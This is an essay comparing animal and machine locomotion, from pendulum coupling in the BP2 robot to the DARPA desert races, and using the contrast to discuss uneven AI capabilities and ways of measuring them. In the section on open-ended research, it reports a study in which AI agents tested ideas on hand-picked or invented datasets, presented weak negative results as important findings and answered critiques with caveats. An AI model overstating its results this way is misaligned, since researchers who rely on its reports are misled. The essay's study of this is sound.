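The research starts from a 1665 observation by the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step. Each pendulum pushed the beam slightly, and the beam passed the push on to the other pendulum.

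Suppose that two pendulums, each with a weight m on a light rod of length l, hang from a beam of mass M. If the beam cannot move, a motor at the top of each rod needs a torque of ml²α to give its pendulum an angular acceleration α, leaving gravity aside. If the beam can slide and both pendulums swing the same way through small angles, the beam moves in the opposite direction. Each weight then travels a shorter distance, and the torque falls to

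ml²α × M/(M + 2m)

Each motor needs only a third of the original torque when the beam is as heavy as one pendulum, but 91 per cent when the beam is 20 times as heavy as one pendulum. A robot with light legs and a heavy body therefore gains little from the effect. BP2's legs make up about 31 per cent of its weight, judging by the masses in the team's model.

This simple version cannot explain BP2 on its own. If the pendulums swing in opposite directions, their pushes on the beam cancel and neither motor saves anything. The team's model of BP2 assumes a trot, in which the two diagonal pairs of legs swing in nearly opposite directions. But that model also has a body that tips forwards and backwards and legs with several moving parts, so forces can pass between the parts in other ways.

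In that model, these forces help the thigh motor just as the thigh reverses direction, when the motor alone is too weak. The faster the robot runs, the larger the share of the work they do relative to the motor. The team then used a computer to select the gear ratio, leg length and spring stiffness together with the running motion. The result was a gear ratio of 8.5:1, legs of 35 centimetres and springs of 6,000 newtons per metre.

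The best evidence that this approach works is a comparison with HOUND. The two robots had similar peak motor power, 1,765 watts for BP2 and 1,706 for HOUND, but BP2 ran 65 per cent faster. HOUND's weight of 45 kg explains part of the difference. Multiplying weight by top speed and dividing by peak power gives 2.1 for BP2 and 1.7 for HOUND, an advantage of about 28 per cent.

The paper reports a much larger advantage. It divides by the product of a motor's maximum torque and maximum speed, which gives 1.48 for BP2 and 0.67 for HOUND. HOUND's motors can spin four times as fast as BP2's, so this method counts a lot of power HOUND never used.

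The team did not build a second BP2 with lighter legs and the same motors, so nobody can tell how much of its speed comes from coupling. Springs, studded feet and a better controller may also have contributed. The theory covers only running in a straight line, and the team rewarded the controller for keeping the legs from moving sideways. BP2 is evidence that a designer can gain speed by matching a robot's parts to one another, but it is not evidence that the same method would help BP2 turn.

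### Five subsystems compared

Two years before the robot records, Samuel Burden and four other researchers tried to explain why animals ran so much better than machines. Their review, *Why animals can outrun robots* (2024), divides a runner into five subsystems, and each author covered the one he knew best. Power is the supply of energy, the frame is the structure that carries the load, and actuation is the muscles or motors. Sensing includes eyes, cameras and joint sensors, and control turns what the runner senses into movement.

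The review found that, with few exceptions, engineered parts matched or outperformed their biological counterparts. Yet animals did better than robots on agility, range and robustness (the ability to keep going despite disturbance). The review concludes that the animals' advantage comes from how their parts work together, which it calls integration.

Good parts may not make a good runner. A stronger motor, for example, usually weighs more, so the leg becomes heavier and hits the ground harder. The frame then has to be stronger, which adds more weight, and the motor has to swing all of it. Tao and colleagues describe the same problem, noting that robot motors already surpass muscle in peak torque and power-to-weight ratio, but that robots have not gained a matching lead in speed.

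The paper reaches its conclusion by elimination. It looked for an explanation in the individual parts, found none, and attributed the gap to how the parts are integrated, without directly measuring integration in animals and robots. This reasoning works only if the paper compared the right properties of each part. A motor might beat a muscle on power and torque but be worse on some property that matters more when a foot lands on a loose stone.

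### Fuel, sensors and missing measures

In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a commentary on the review, Burden discusses several exceptions and doubts. The clearest exception is fuel. He estimates that, without refuelling, a runner powered by an animal's metabolism could go about ten times as far as one with a petrol engine and nearly a hundred times as far as one with batteries. This advantage disappears if the runner can refuel or recharge along the way.

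The comparison with batteries is easy to believe. A kilogram of body fat holds about 37 megajoules, so 200 grams store as much energy as Raibo2's entire battery. Muscles waste most of that energy, but fat still has a large advantage. The figure for petrol is harder to explain, since petrol holds slightly more energy per kilogram than fat. Any tenfold advantage must come from the weight and inefficiency of the engine and transmission.

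Sensing is another possible exception. Animals have sensors throughout their skin, muscles and joints, and Burden accepts that these could make them more agile and robust. He doubts that sensing explains the gap, because engineers would not know how to build an excellent runner even with perfect information. A simulation can supply perfect information, and the teacher that Lee and colleagues trained for ANYmal had much of it. The resulting robot walked reliably but did not gallop over rocks. This is weak support for Burden's view, because reliable walking was what Lee's team wanted.

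The comparison of control systems is the least satisfactory. Burden and his colleagues compared brains with electronic circuits that imitate nerve cells, although most robots use ordinary processors. Burden says they did this because there was no high-performing ordinary controller to compare with those of animals. He also admits that artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones. A cockroach has more neurons than the largest of these circuits.

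Burden concludes that robots could do much more with less computation if they had the right bodies and engineers knew how to use them. He cites a parasitic wasp that loses more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons before it becomes an adult, yet can still fly, find a host and infect it.

A recent soft robot partly supports the point about bodies. Engineers at the University of California, San Diego, built a six-legged machine that runs at 4.72 m/s with no electronics, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *تطوير أسرع روبوت مرن في العالم يعمل دون مكونات إلكترونية*. Compressed air flowing through its valves and chambers moves the legs in sequence. It ran on concrete, gravel, grass and sand, but it needs a hose to an outside air supply and cannot yet steer.

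Researchers originally planned a comprehensive data sheet covering runners from ants to elephants, but they could not find adequate measures of agility, range or robustness. One idea was to calculate every position and speed that a runner could reach from its current state. A four-legged robot's position and speeds take 36 numbers to describe, so allowing ten values for each would give 10³⁶ combinations.

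Burden also gives a social reason. The team did not want to criticise colleagues' robots or argue about why each had scored badly, so they compared animals and robots only in broad categories, where they expected no reasonable person to dispute the animals' lead. That was a fair judgement in 2024, but it makes the review hard to test, because without a number for agility nobody can say how much of the gap a new robot has closed.

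### What the 2026 races change

Robots have beaten the best human sprinters and distance runners on prepared ground, so Burden's commentary is no longer right to treat it as obvious that animals beat robots at running and at any legged task that involves significant momentum. Horses, greyhounds and cheetahs still have higher top speeds than robots.

His remark about ordinary processors is also out of date. BP2's controller ran 200 times a second on an Intel Atom, a small low-power chip, and made the robot faster than almost any person. At least for running in a straight line, there is no longer a reason to compare brains only with imitation nerve cells.

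Animals are still more agile than legged robots. The 400-metre and 1,500-metre races presumably included bends, so the robots can turn while running. Running at 10.5 m/s around the bends of a standard track, which have a radius of about 36.5 metres, takes a sideways force of 0.3 times body weight. The cheetahs in Botswana used more than three times that force, relative to body weight, in their hardest turns, and they could brake within a few strides. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, told Reuters that she had not yet seen a robot run, decide to avoid an obstacle and slow down for it.

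The races also don't refute the claim about robustness. Lightning needed help after hitting a barricade on a road prepared for the event. A person who hit a barrier might fall too, but elite runners seldom hit one and don't need a padded wall behind the finish.

Range is harder to judge. Raibo2 and Lightning can cover distances that almost no legged robot could have managed a few years ago. But a humanoid called Qestr covered only about 3 km of an Antarctic race in November 2026 before its battery failed at −24°C, according to Men's Fitness' *A robot tried an Antarctic ultra. It lasted 3 km* (2026). The human winner ran 100 miles (161 km) in just over 17 hours. Qestr was only 80 cm tall and probably not among the best robots, and the winner could presumably eat on the way. The result fits Burden's point about fuel, but a larger robot with a heated battery would be a better test.

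Researchers disagree about how much the race results reflect integration. In Down To Earth's *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, a robotics researcher credits China's ability to combine motors, gears, sensors, software and manufacturing, along with controllers trained in simulation. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the half marathon reflects the quality of Chinese hardware more than any scientific advance. The Beijing centre changed Tiangong Ultra's body, motors and software in the same year, so the effects of these changes can't be separated using its race time alone. To separate the effect of the software, someone would have to race both the 2025 and 2026 robots with each year's software.

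## What separates the easy part of locomotion from the hard part

Legged robots now outrun people on a track, so legs alone do not make a machine slow. Something else must explain why engineers mastered some parts of locomotion early and still find others hard. Speed may be easy because adding power increases it. Roads and rails may have removed the difficult part of the job, or human drivers may have handled it. Evolution may have had longer to work on movement than on anything else engineers try to copy. Or the motors, simulators and money that walking machines needed may have arrived late. Several of these could be true at once, but they make different predictions.

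### More power

If speed depends mainly on power, machines should beat animals at any task measured by a single number that a stronger engine can raise. Trains and cars fit this well, since bigger boilers and stronger engines did much to make them faster. An engineer can add a second engine to a car, but a cheetah with twice the muscle would also need heavier bones to support it.

Power explains less about how fast legged machines run. The robots BP2 and HOUND have almost the same peak motor power, yet BP2 ran 65 per cent faster. On rough ground, extra power may not help at all. A wheel cannot climb a step as high as its axle, however hard it is pushed horizontally, and a more powerful ANYmal would still have had to find its footholds on the mountain path.

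The idea that speed is easy because it is a single number holds up better. A team with a stopwatch can tell within an afternoon whether a change has made its robot faster. Burden and his colleagues could not find an adequate measure of agility, so a team that wants a more agile robot has no comparable test.

### Smoother ground

If roads and rails remove the difficulty of locomotion, both wheeled and legged machines should perform much better on prepared ground than on rough ground, and animals should lose less performance on rough ground. The evidence is consistent with both predictions. On its mountain hike, ANYmal averaged less than half the speed it could reach on flat ground, partly because it was climbing. The wild cheetahs in Botswana ran about as fast in dense vegetation as in open grassland.

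Walking machines were slow even on smooth ground, including Honda's ASIMO on level floors and the humanoids that raced on a track in Beijing in 2025. A road removes nearly all the difficulty of moving for a car, but a two-legged robot still has to balance on it.

### Cars without drivers

A driver who sees a rock ahead judges whether the car will clear it and steers around it if not. If this is the hard part of locomotion, a vehicle that can cross a desert with a driver should fail without one. DARPA came close to testing this with two races for self-driving vehicles in the Mojave Desert, in 2004 and 2005.

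People could certainly have driven the route. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that DARPA told the teams an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically cover the whole course. Staff in a control vehicle set out behind each robot.

The first DARPA Grand Challenge offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles (229 km) in less than ten hours. Thirteen vehicles started, and none got farther than 7.4 miles. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes how each one failed. Locked brakes ended one run, but most vehicles failed because of where or how they drove. The leader left the road on a mountain bend and got caught on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle, and a third drove through a fence and could not get back. Team TerraMax's truck kept detecting bushes beside the road and reversing away from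 them, and got no farther than 1.2 miles. One vehicle flipped over at its first right-angled turn, and another circled the wrong way in the starting area.

The second race took place 19 months later over 132 miles (212 km), and five of the 23 vehicles finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that a Stanford University team had fitted with sensors and computers, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes, averaging 19.1 mph (31 km/h). Science News Explores' *Robots on the Road, Again* reports that it sometimes exceeded 60 km/h. TerraMax also finished. The distances in DARPA (2006) show that at least 21 of the 23 vehicles went farther than the best one had in 2004.

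Thrun and colleagues treated the race as a software problem. Stanley had to see far ahead because it needed room to brake. Its lasers measured the ground up to 25 metres ahead, but a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 28 metres to stop, so the lasers alone would detect a ditch too late. Stanley also had a camera to look for the road farther ahead and radar to detect large obstacles up to 200 metres away.

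The two races are good evidence that the driver had been doing much of the difficult work, but weaker evidence that machines could do all of it by 2005. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 points along the route, on average about 72 metres apart. The list also set the width of the permitted corridor, from 3 to 30 metres, and a speed limit for each part. People had therefore already chosen the route and judged how fast it was safe to go. Much of the course followed gravel roads and trails, and in many places a vehicle that left the middle of the route sank into soft sand.

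At the speed limits, the course would have taken about six hours, so Stanley was only 15 per cent slower than the rules allowed. This impressive result does not show how Stanley compared with a good human driver, who might have gone faster without the limits. The rules permitted vehicles with legs, but to finish in ten hours, a walking machine would have had to average 21 km/h, nearly twice the speed BigDog reached in the laboratory.

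Taking away the list of points made the problem much harder. DARPA later acknowledged in *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* that self-driving had advanced more slowly off-road than on roads, and blamed the complexity of the terrain. Its RACER programme, which began in 2021, aimed to match or beat human drivers' off-road speeds, according to DARPA (2022). In one round of tests, the vehicles made more than 55 driverless runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), Army Technology reports. DARPA says the software can now drive vehicles across complex terrain without satellite positioning or a mapped route, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*.

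DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) says the promise of the Grand Challenge is being fulfilled after 20 years, though the agency is not the most neutral judge of its own programme. Even so, wheeled vehicles with ample power took about two decades to progress from following a marked trail to finding their own way, and problems with legs cannot explain that delay.

Even a skilled human operator could not coordinate the four legs of General Electric's walking truck for long. On a road, though, a human operator may add very little. In the 2026 Beijing half marathon, the fastest remote-controlled robot beat the fastest self-steering one by only about 4 per cent.

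### A billion years of evolution

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that sensing and movement had evolved over a billion years, but abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000. In his view, reasoning only seems hard because people have not yet mastered it.

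In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec roughly estimated that computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement. He used pi to illustrate the arithmetic comparison. William Shanks spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months. The estimate for movement is much harder to interpret because walking has no similar unit to count.

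Moravec's claim that the oldest skills take engineers longest to reproduce fits the fact that computers beat the world chess champion 25 years before a robot hiked up the Etzel, but it does not explain why some kinds of locomotion are harder to reproduce than others. Sprinting is about as old as scrambling over rocks, yet machines passed the cheetah's top speed in the middle of the nineteenth century.

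Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, agrees that a skill's age alone does not make it hard to reproduce. He points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that a skill will be hard to reproduce only if it is old and being better at it has greatly helped animals survive and breed. Communication fails the second condition because speaking well brings little benefit if other animals cannot understand.

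Erdil also argues that the genome is too small to store the strength of every connection in the brain. He estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes, although two bits per base pair would give 750. By either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small. Erdil concludes that the brain's structure and way of learning evolved, and that each animal learns the rest.

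This may be less true of walking than of most skills. A healthy foal usually stands within an hour or so of birth, long before it could have learned to by trial and error. A controller for legs can also be small. A network of 100,000 connections, stored at one byte each, would take about a tenth of a megabyte and fit easily into a genome. Evolution could therefore have shaped the gait itself as well as the ability to learn one.

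Erdil suggests judging how much evolution has improved a skill by how much people differ in it. Where they differ little, he argues, evolution has probably been improving the skill for a long time, and machines should take longer to catch up. The best mathematicians may be ten times as productive as typical ones, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's. A commenter on the essay applied this test to running, noting that an ordinary person could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times the fastest runner's time of about two. Another commenter objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained.

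By this test, running should have been one of the last skills machines mastered, yet a robot beat the human half-marathon record 16 months after the essay appeared. Erdil offered the test only as one signal among many, and people may be a poor example because they are slow runners for their size. He could also reply that running on a flat road does not require most of the abilities evolution perfected. That defence is reasonable, but it explains the robot's success by the flatness of the road rather than by the test.

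Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he writes that nobody has tested it and that it mostly reflects what researchers choose to work on. Suppose 100 tasks are split evenly into four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Difficulty for people then does not predict difficulty for machines. But researchers have little reason to discuss noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, or predicting share prices, which is hard for both. If they ignore those two groups, every remaining task is easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse.

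The same bias can affect comparisons of locomotion. A car and a goat can both cross an empty car park, and a deep bog will stop both, so neither makes an interesting example. People write about motorways and boulder fields instead, because the car and the goat perform differently there.

Narayanan also argues that the paradox has no predictive power. Researchers cited computer vision as an example of a hard problem until it improved dramatically around 2012, through ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. He warned that robotics could have a similar breakthrough. The sprint times of 2026 support that warning, although he did not predict them.

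His most useful point for locomotion is that a computer can reason well in a closed setting such as chess, where the rules cover everything that can happen, and much less reliably in an open one, where they do not. A running track is closed in this sense, while a hillside is open. This distinction describes the difference between them better than the age of a skill does, because it allows running to be easy in one place and hard in another.

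### Parts that arrived late

Walking machines improved soon after engineers had fast simulators and motors with low gear ratios, which largely fits the view that only a lack of better parts had held them back.

Moravec himself gave computing power a large role. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that the computers available for robotics ran at about a million instructions a second until around 1990. By the mid-1990s, expensive workstations were 100 times faster, and robots began to do things such as driving long distances at speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster computers. He expected cheap machines to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s, the decade in which legged robots began to hike and sprint.

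The robots did not need a brain's computing power to run. A small, low-power chip is enough for BP2, and faster computers helped mainly in training.

The effect of money is harder to assess. The Adaptive Suspension Vehicle was expensive and still slower than a person on foot, so spending alone did not solve the problem. The Grand Challenge prizes were small by comparison, but applications rose from 106 for the first race to 195 for the second. The Beijing half marathon also drew far more entrants in its second year, when the winning time fell by more than two-thirds. The extra competition probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of better robots.

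Legged robots improved when they did because the motors and simulators they needed became available late. This does not explain why fast running came first on tracks, since a team building a robot to run through a forest could use the same ones.

### What the sprints decide

A car differs from a goat in having wheels and in usually travelling on a road, so comparing the two mixes the effect of wheels with the effect of smooth ground. The 2026 sprints separate these effects because Tiangong Ultra ran on legs on a track. No legged robot has come near its speed on natural ground, so legs alone are not the hard part of locomotion.

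Robots learned to walk on rough ground before they learned to sprint on flat ground. ANYmal completed its mountain hike without falling in 2022, four years before the record sprints. Robots still cannot run reliably on rough ground. At ANYmal's average speed on the hike, a robot has about a second to deal with each half-metre of path. At 10 m/s it covers ten metres in that second, so it must recognise a loose stone from much farther away and has far less time to recover from a mistake.

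Roads and drivers are closely related explanations. A road builder decides in advance where the wheels will go and clears away anything that might stop them. Rails also do the steering. DARPA made some of these decisions in advance with the waypoints it handed out in 2005, without altering the ground. In each case people made the decisions before the vehicle arrived, while an animal on a hillside has to make them as it runs.

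A combination of these explanations therefore accounts best for the split, though the age of the skill adds little. The hard part is choosing and correcting each movement on unprepared ground, and it gets harder with speed. Balance was a separate obstacle for legged machines and kept them slow even on flat floors until engineers had suitable motors and training methods. Power explains how far wheeled machines pulled ahead once the ground was smooth.

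A better test than this collection of separate trials would have one robot and one person each run the same distance on a track and on a forest path. If rough ground is the main obstacle, the robot should lose a much larger share of its speed on the path than the person does.

### Is locomotion typical?

Human-made devices and living things do many of the same jobs, such as pumping blood and collecting sunlight. In an informal survey, Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, found that the devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts for the same performance. He estimated that a dialysis machine uses about 1,000 times as much energy as a kidney, and an artificial heart 10 to 100 times as much as a real one.

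His survey lists machines as using about 100 times as much energy as animals for locomotion, but shows no calculation. Measurements of legged robots do not support so large a gap. Per unit of weight and distance, ANYmal D uses 2.6 times as much energy as a dog, and even the older ANYmal C uses only about four times as much. Raibo2 uses less than an animal of its size would. On wheels, an electric car uses less than a quarter as much as a trotting horse by the same measure. Either locomotion is atypical in its energy use, or the general rule is too pessimistic.

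Solar power shows how much the rule depends on the measure. Christiano says solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than plants, but he also calculates that a panel takes about 4,000 days to generate the energy used to make it, while the fastest-growing water plants take half a day to capture the energy used to make them. He got the 4,000-day figure by converting the panel's price into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, which counts wages and profits as if they were electricity. Counting only the energy used in manufacture usually gives one or two years, which makes the plants faster by a factor of roughly 1,000 instead of 8,000.

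A more systematic comparison has barely begun. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* is a plan to collect data on more than 30 problems, including running, balancing, travelling quickly and travelling long distances. The group announced it in *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). One aim was to find out how long engineers take to go from half of evolution's best performance to matching it, and then to doubling it. The project page reports no results, and the comparisons AI Impacts lists on its wiki all concern flight.

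Speed records give a rough idea of how long machines took to catch up with running animals. In 1829 the Rocket reached 46 per cent of the speed of Sharp's cheetah, and trains probably matched the cheetah 17 to 27 years later. By 1903 they were roughly twice as fast. Humanoid robots went from 45 per cent of Usain Bolt's average speed to beating it in one year. However, the humanoid teams could draw on decades of work on other legged robots, and two cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

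In flight, the winner depends even more clearly on the measure. AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals with ten machines. The monarch butterfly flew about 200 times as far per unit of energy as the best machine, a solar-powered aircraft called the Airbus Zephyr S. But when the measure was mass times distance per unit of energy, the Zephyr scored about 50 times as high as the best animal, the wandering albatross.

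The Zephyr's victory also depends on which energy is counted. Its score of 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule implies that its drag is less than a thousandth of its weight, while for the best gliders the figure is about a seventieth. The calculation must leave out most of the sunlight the Zephyr used, and AI Impacts says that it excluded energy gained from the sun and from air currents. Without the Zephyr, the albatross wins with a score of 2.2, against 0.61 for the best machine, a Boeing 747, but the albatross also gets energy from the wind.

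The same two measures give opposite rankings on land. The table uses the earlier cost-of-transport estimates and Taylor's equation for a 20-gram mouse running at 0.5 m/s.

| Mover | Energy per metre, in joules | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 20 g | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Raibo2, marathon | 109 | 0.25 |
| Dog, 30 kg | 140 | 0.48 |
| Electric car | 650 | 0.04 |
| Horse, trotting | 880 | 0.18 |
| Electric train, 400 tonnes | 72,000 | 0.02 |

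A mouse can travel nearly 50,000 times as far as a train on the same energy, but the train uses only about 1/400 as much energy to move each kilogram the same distance. Energy per kilogram is the relevant measure for delivering coal, while total energy might matter more for sending a message. Both figures assume that the train has a track. It couldn't move on a scree slope however much energy it used, so a fair comparison of running or fast travel would need separate figures for each kind of ground.

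## What the split suggests about uneven AI capabilities

In 2026 one AI model solved nearly every problem in a test of research-level mathematics, while other models worked on open research questions and wrote papers that experts rejected. AI researchers call such a mixture of strengths and weaknesses jagged. It resembles the capability profile of a robot that outruns Usain Bolt on a track but has never come near that speed in a forest, and the resemblance suggests an argument:

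1. Machines passed animals early where success was one measurable quantity in a controlled setting.
2. They lagged where many abilities had to work together in unpredictable conditions.
3. AI tasks divide in the same way.
4. AI will therefore be far above humans at some tasks while below them at others, and a record in one task will be a poor guide to the rest.

### One number in a controlled setting

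Trains and cars support the claim about single quantities, but legged robots fit it less well. Engineers already had level floors and stopwatches in 2000, when Honda's ASIMO walked at 1.6 km/h, yet no humanoid beat the best human sprinters until 2026. A clear measure in a controlled setting helps engineers improve a machine quickly once they have a method that works, but it does not give them the method.

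AI can improve quickly at mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the test in September 2026.

Developers can apply reinforcement learning, the method that taught ANYmal to walk, wherever a program can score the answer. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives this as a reason for AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming. She contrasts these subjects with arranging a child's summer camps, which takes no great intellect but is hard to score.

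A model can still fail a controlled task with one right answer. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when a problem included an irrelevant detail of this kind. Newer models may avoid this particular mistake, but nothing in the history of transport resembles it, since irrelevant details such as the colour of a station don't make a train derail.

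*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, treats AI errors as local and hard to predict. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Unlike a driver who can see where the tarmac ends, a user often can't tell where a model stops being reliable, so even a model with a high average score can be hard to use.

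### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, more for experiments, and full web access. It had to write its own paper without seeing the original. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

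The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and they presented weak negative results as important findings. The original researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

A larger budget would probably not have helped, since both agents spent less than half of their credit for the model and stopped with hours left. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the original authors later raised and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same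 problems appeared.

In other experiments the team cites, agents beat human experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. Agents therefore seem to do well within AI research when someone else has decided what to measure, and badly when they must decide themselves. This difference most closely resembles the one between a track and a hillside, and it is the best support for the claim that AI tasks divide the way locomotion does.

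It is still weak support. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Toner, who had already argued that AI might stay uneven, co-wrote the study. More importantly, no second team of people spent six days on the same questions, so nobody knows how the agents would compare with people given the same time. The agents fell short of finished papers that experts had worked on for months, but most competent researchers would probably also fail to produce a top conference paper in less than a week.

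The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, offers broader evidence from before December 2025. It lists unusual problems and unfamiliar interfaces among AI systems' weaknesses. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. These findings fit the analogy well. But heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary, mentions another weakness, counting objects, which neither requires many abilities nor involves unpredictable conditions.

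Other differences between tasks matter too. Arvind Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox who also co-wrote the agent study, stresses the consequences of errors in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a shopping agent's mistakes cost real money. Toner adds that some tasks depend on knowledge that is hard to put into text, and that in others somebody is trying to make the system fail. Errors in locomotion also vary in how serious they are, since a slip on a lawn matters less than one beside a cliff. A cheetah faces an opponent when the impala it is chasing dodges, but none of the robot trials included one.

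### Why two percentages do not show unevenness

GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 per cent with access to tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, according to OpenAI's table in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A percentage depends on the choice of questions, so this score does not necessarily show a weakness, even though it is well below the model's 97.6 per cent in mathematics. If the examiners removed every question that Astra got wrong, its score would rise to 100 per cent without any change to the model.

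Mistakes in a test also affect the score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If a typical professor could answer 5 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam and none of the Tier 4 problems, Astra would be far ahead on both, and we could not use either score to identify a task at which people are better.

A comparison with people needs their scores on the same questions. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose calculating

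z = (x − μ)/σ

for each task, where x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how much people differ. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. The team, from Google DeepMind, limits z to between −3 and 3, so that one enormous lead does not swamp everything else. Their jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z values across tasks. It is zero if the model is equally far above or below people at everything.

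In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 13.2 of 15 problems in an American mathematics contest. Human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model's z-score was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41 per cent. People averaged 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8, so its z-score was −1.02. Here the model really was better than the average human participant at one task and worse at the other.

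The last row of the table adds an imaginary model with full marks on both tests.

| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual puzzles, z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Full marks on both | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

The perfect model still has a J of 0.47, because people score higher on the puzzles than on the mathematics, which leaves a model less room to outscore them. Some of the measured unevenness therefore comes from the tests. The human groups also differ, and the mathematics contestants are much better at mathematics than most adults, so a comparison with ordinary people would put both Gemini models further ahead. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to describe a model.

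*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a fuller version, with human samples for ten mental faculties such as reasoning and attention, but its example profiles are of hypothetical systems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored real models on ten abilities, using tests based on those psychologists give people. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching a well-educated adult in all ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

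| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's, but its scores were slightly more uneven, with a standard deviation across the ten abilities of 3.1 points compared with 2.7. The scale probably understates the unevenness, because a model gets no extra credit for being better than a well-educated adult. The table is evidence that a model can improve greatly without becoming more even, but it doesn't describe today's systems, since both models are old as of late 2026.

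A total can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore varies how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, a single zero makes the total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, which would hide the progress between them. Neither kind of total helps much in judging whether a model can do a particular job.

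### The objection from a general factor

Locomotive builders could double a train's speed without helping anyone build a walking machine. AI models, by contrast, tend to improve at many things together. Epoch AI compared 17 tests and found that the median rank correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in exactly the same order on both. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. If one ability determines all these scores, a record score in mathematics should be good evidence of how well a model does everything else.

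The correlations look higher than they would among models of the same age. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlation even if current models have quite different strengths.

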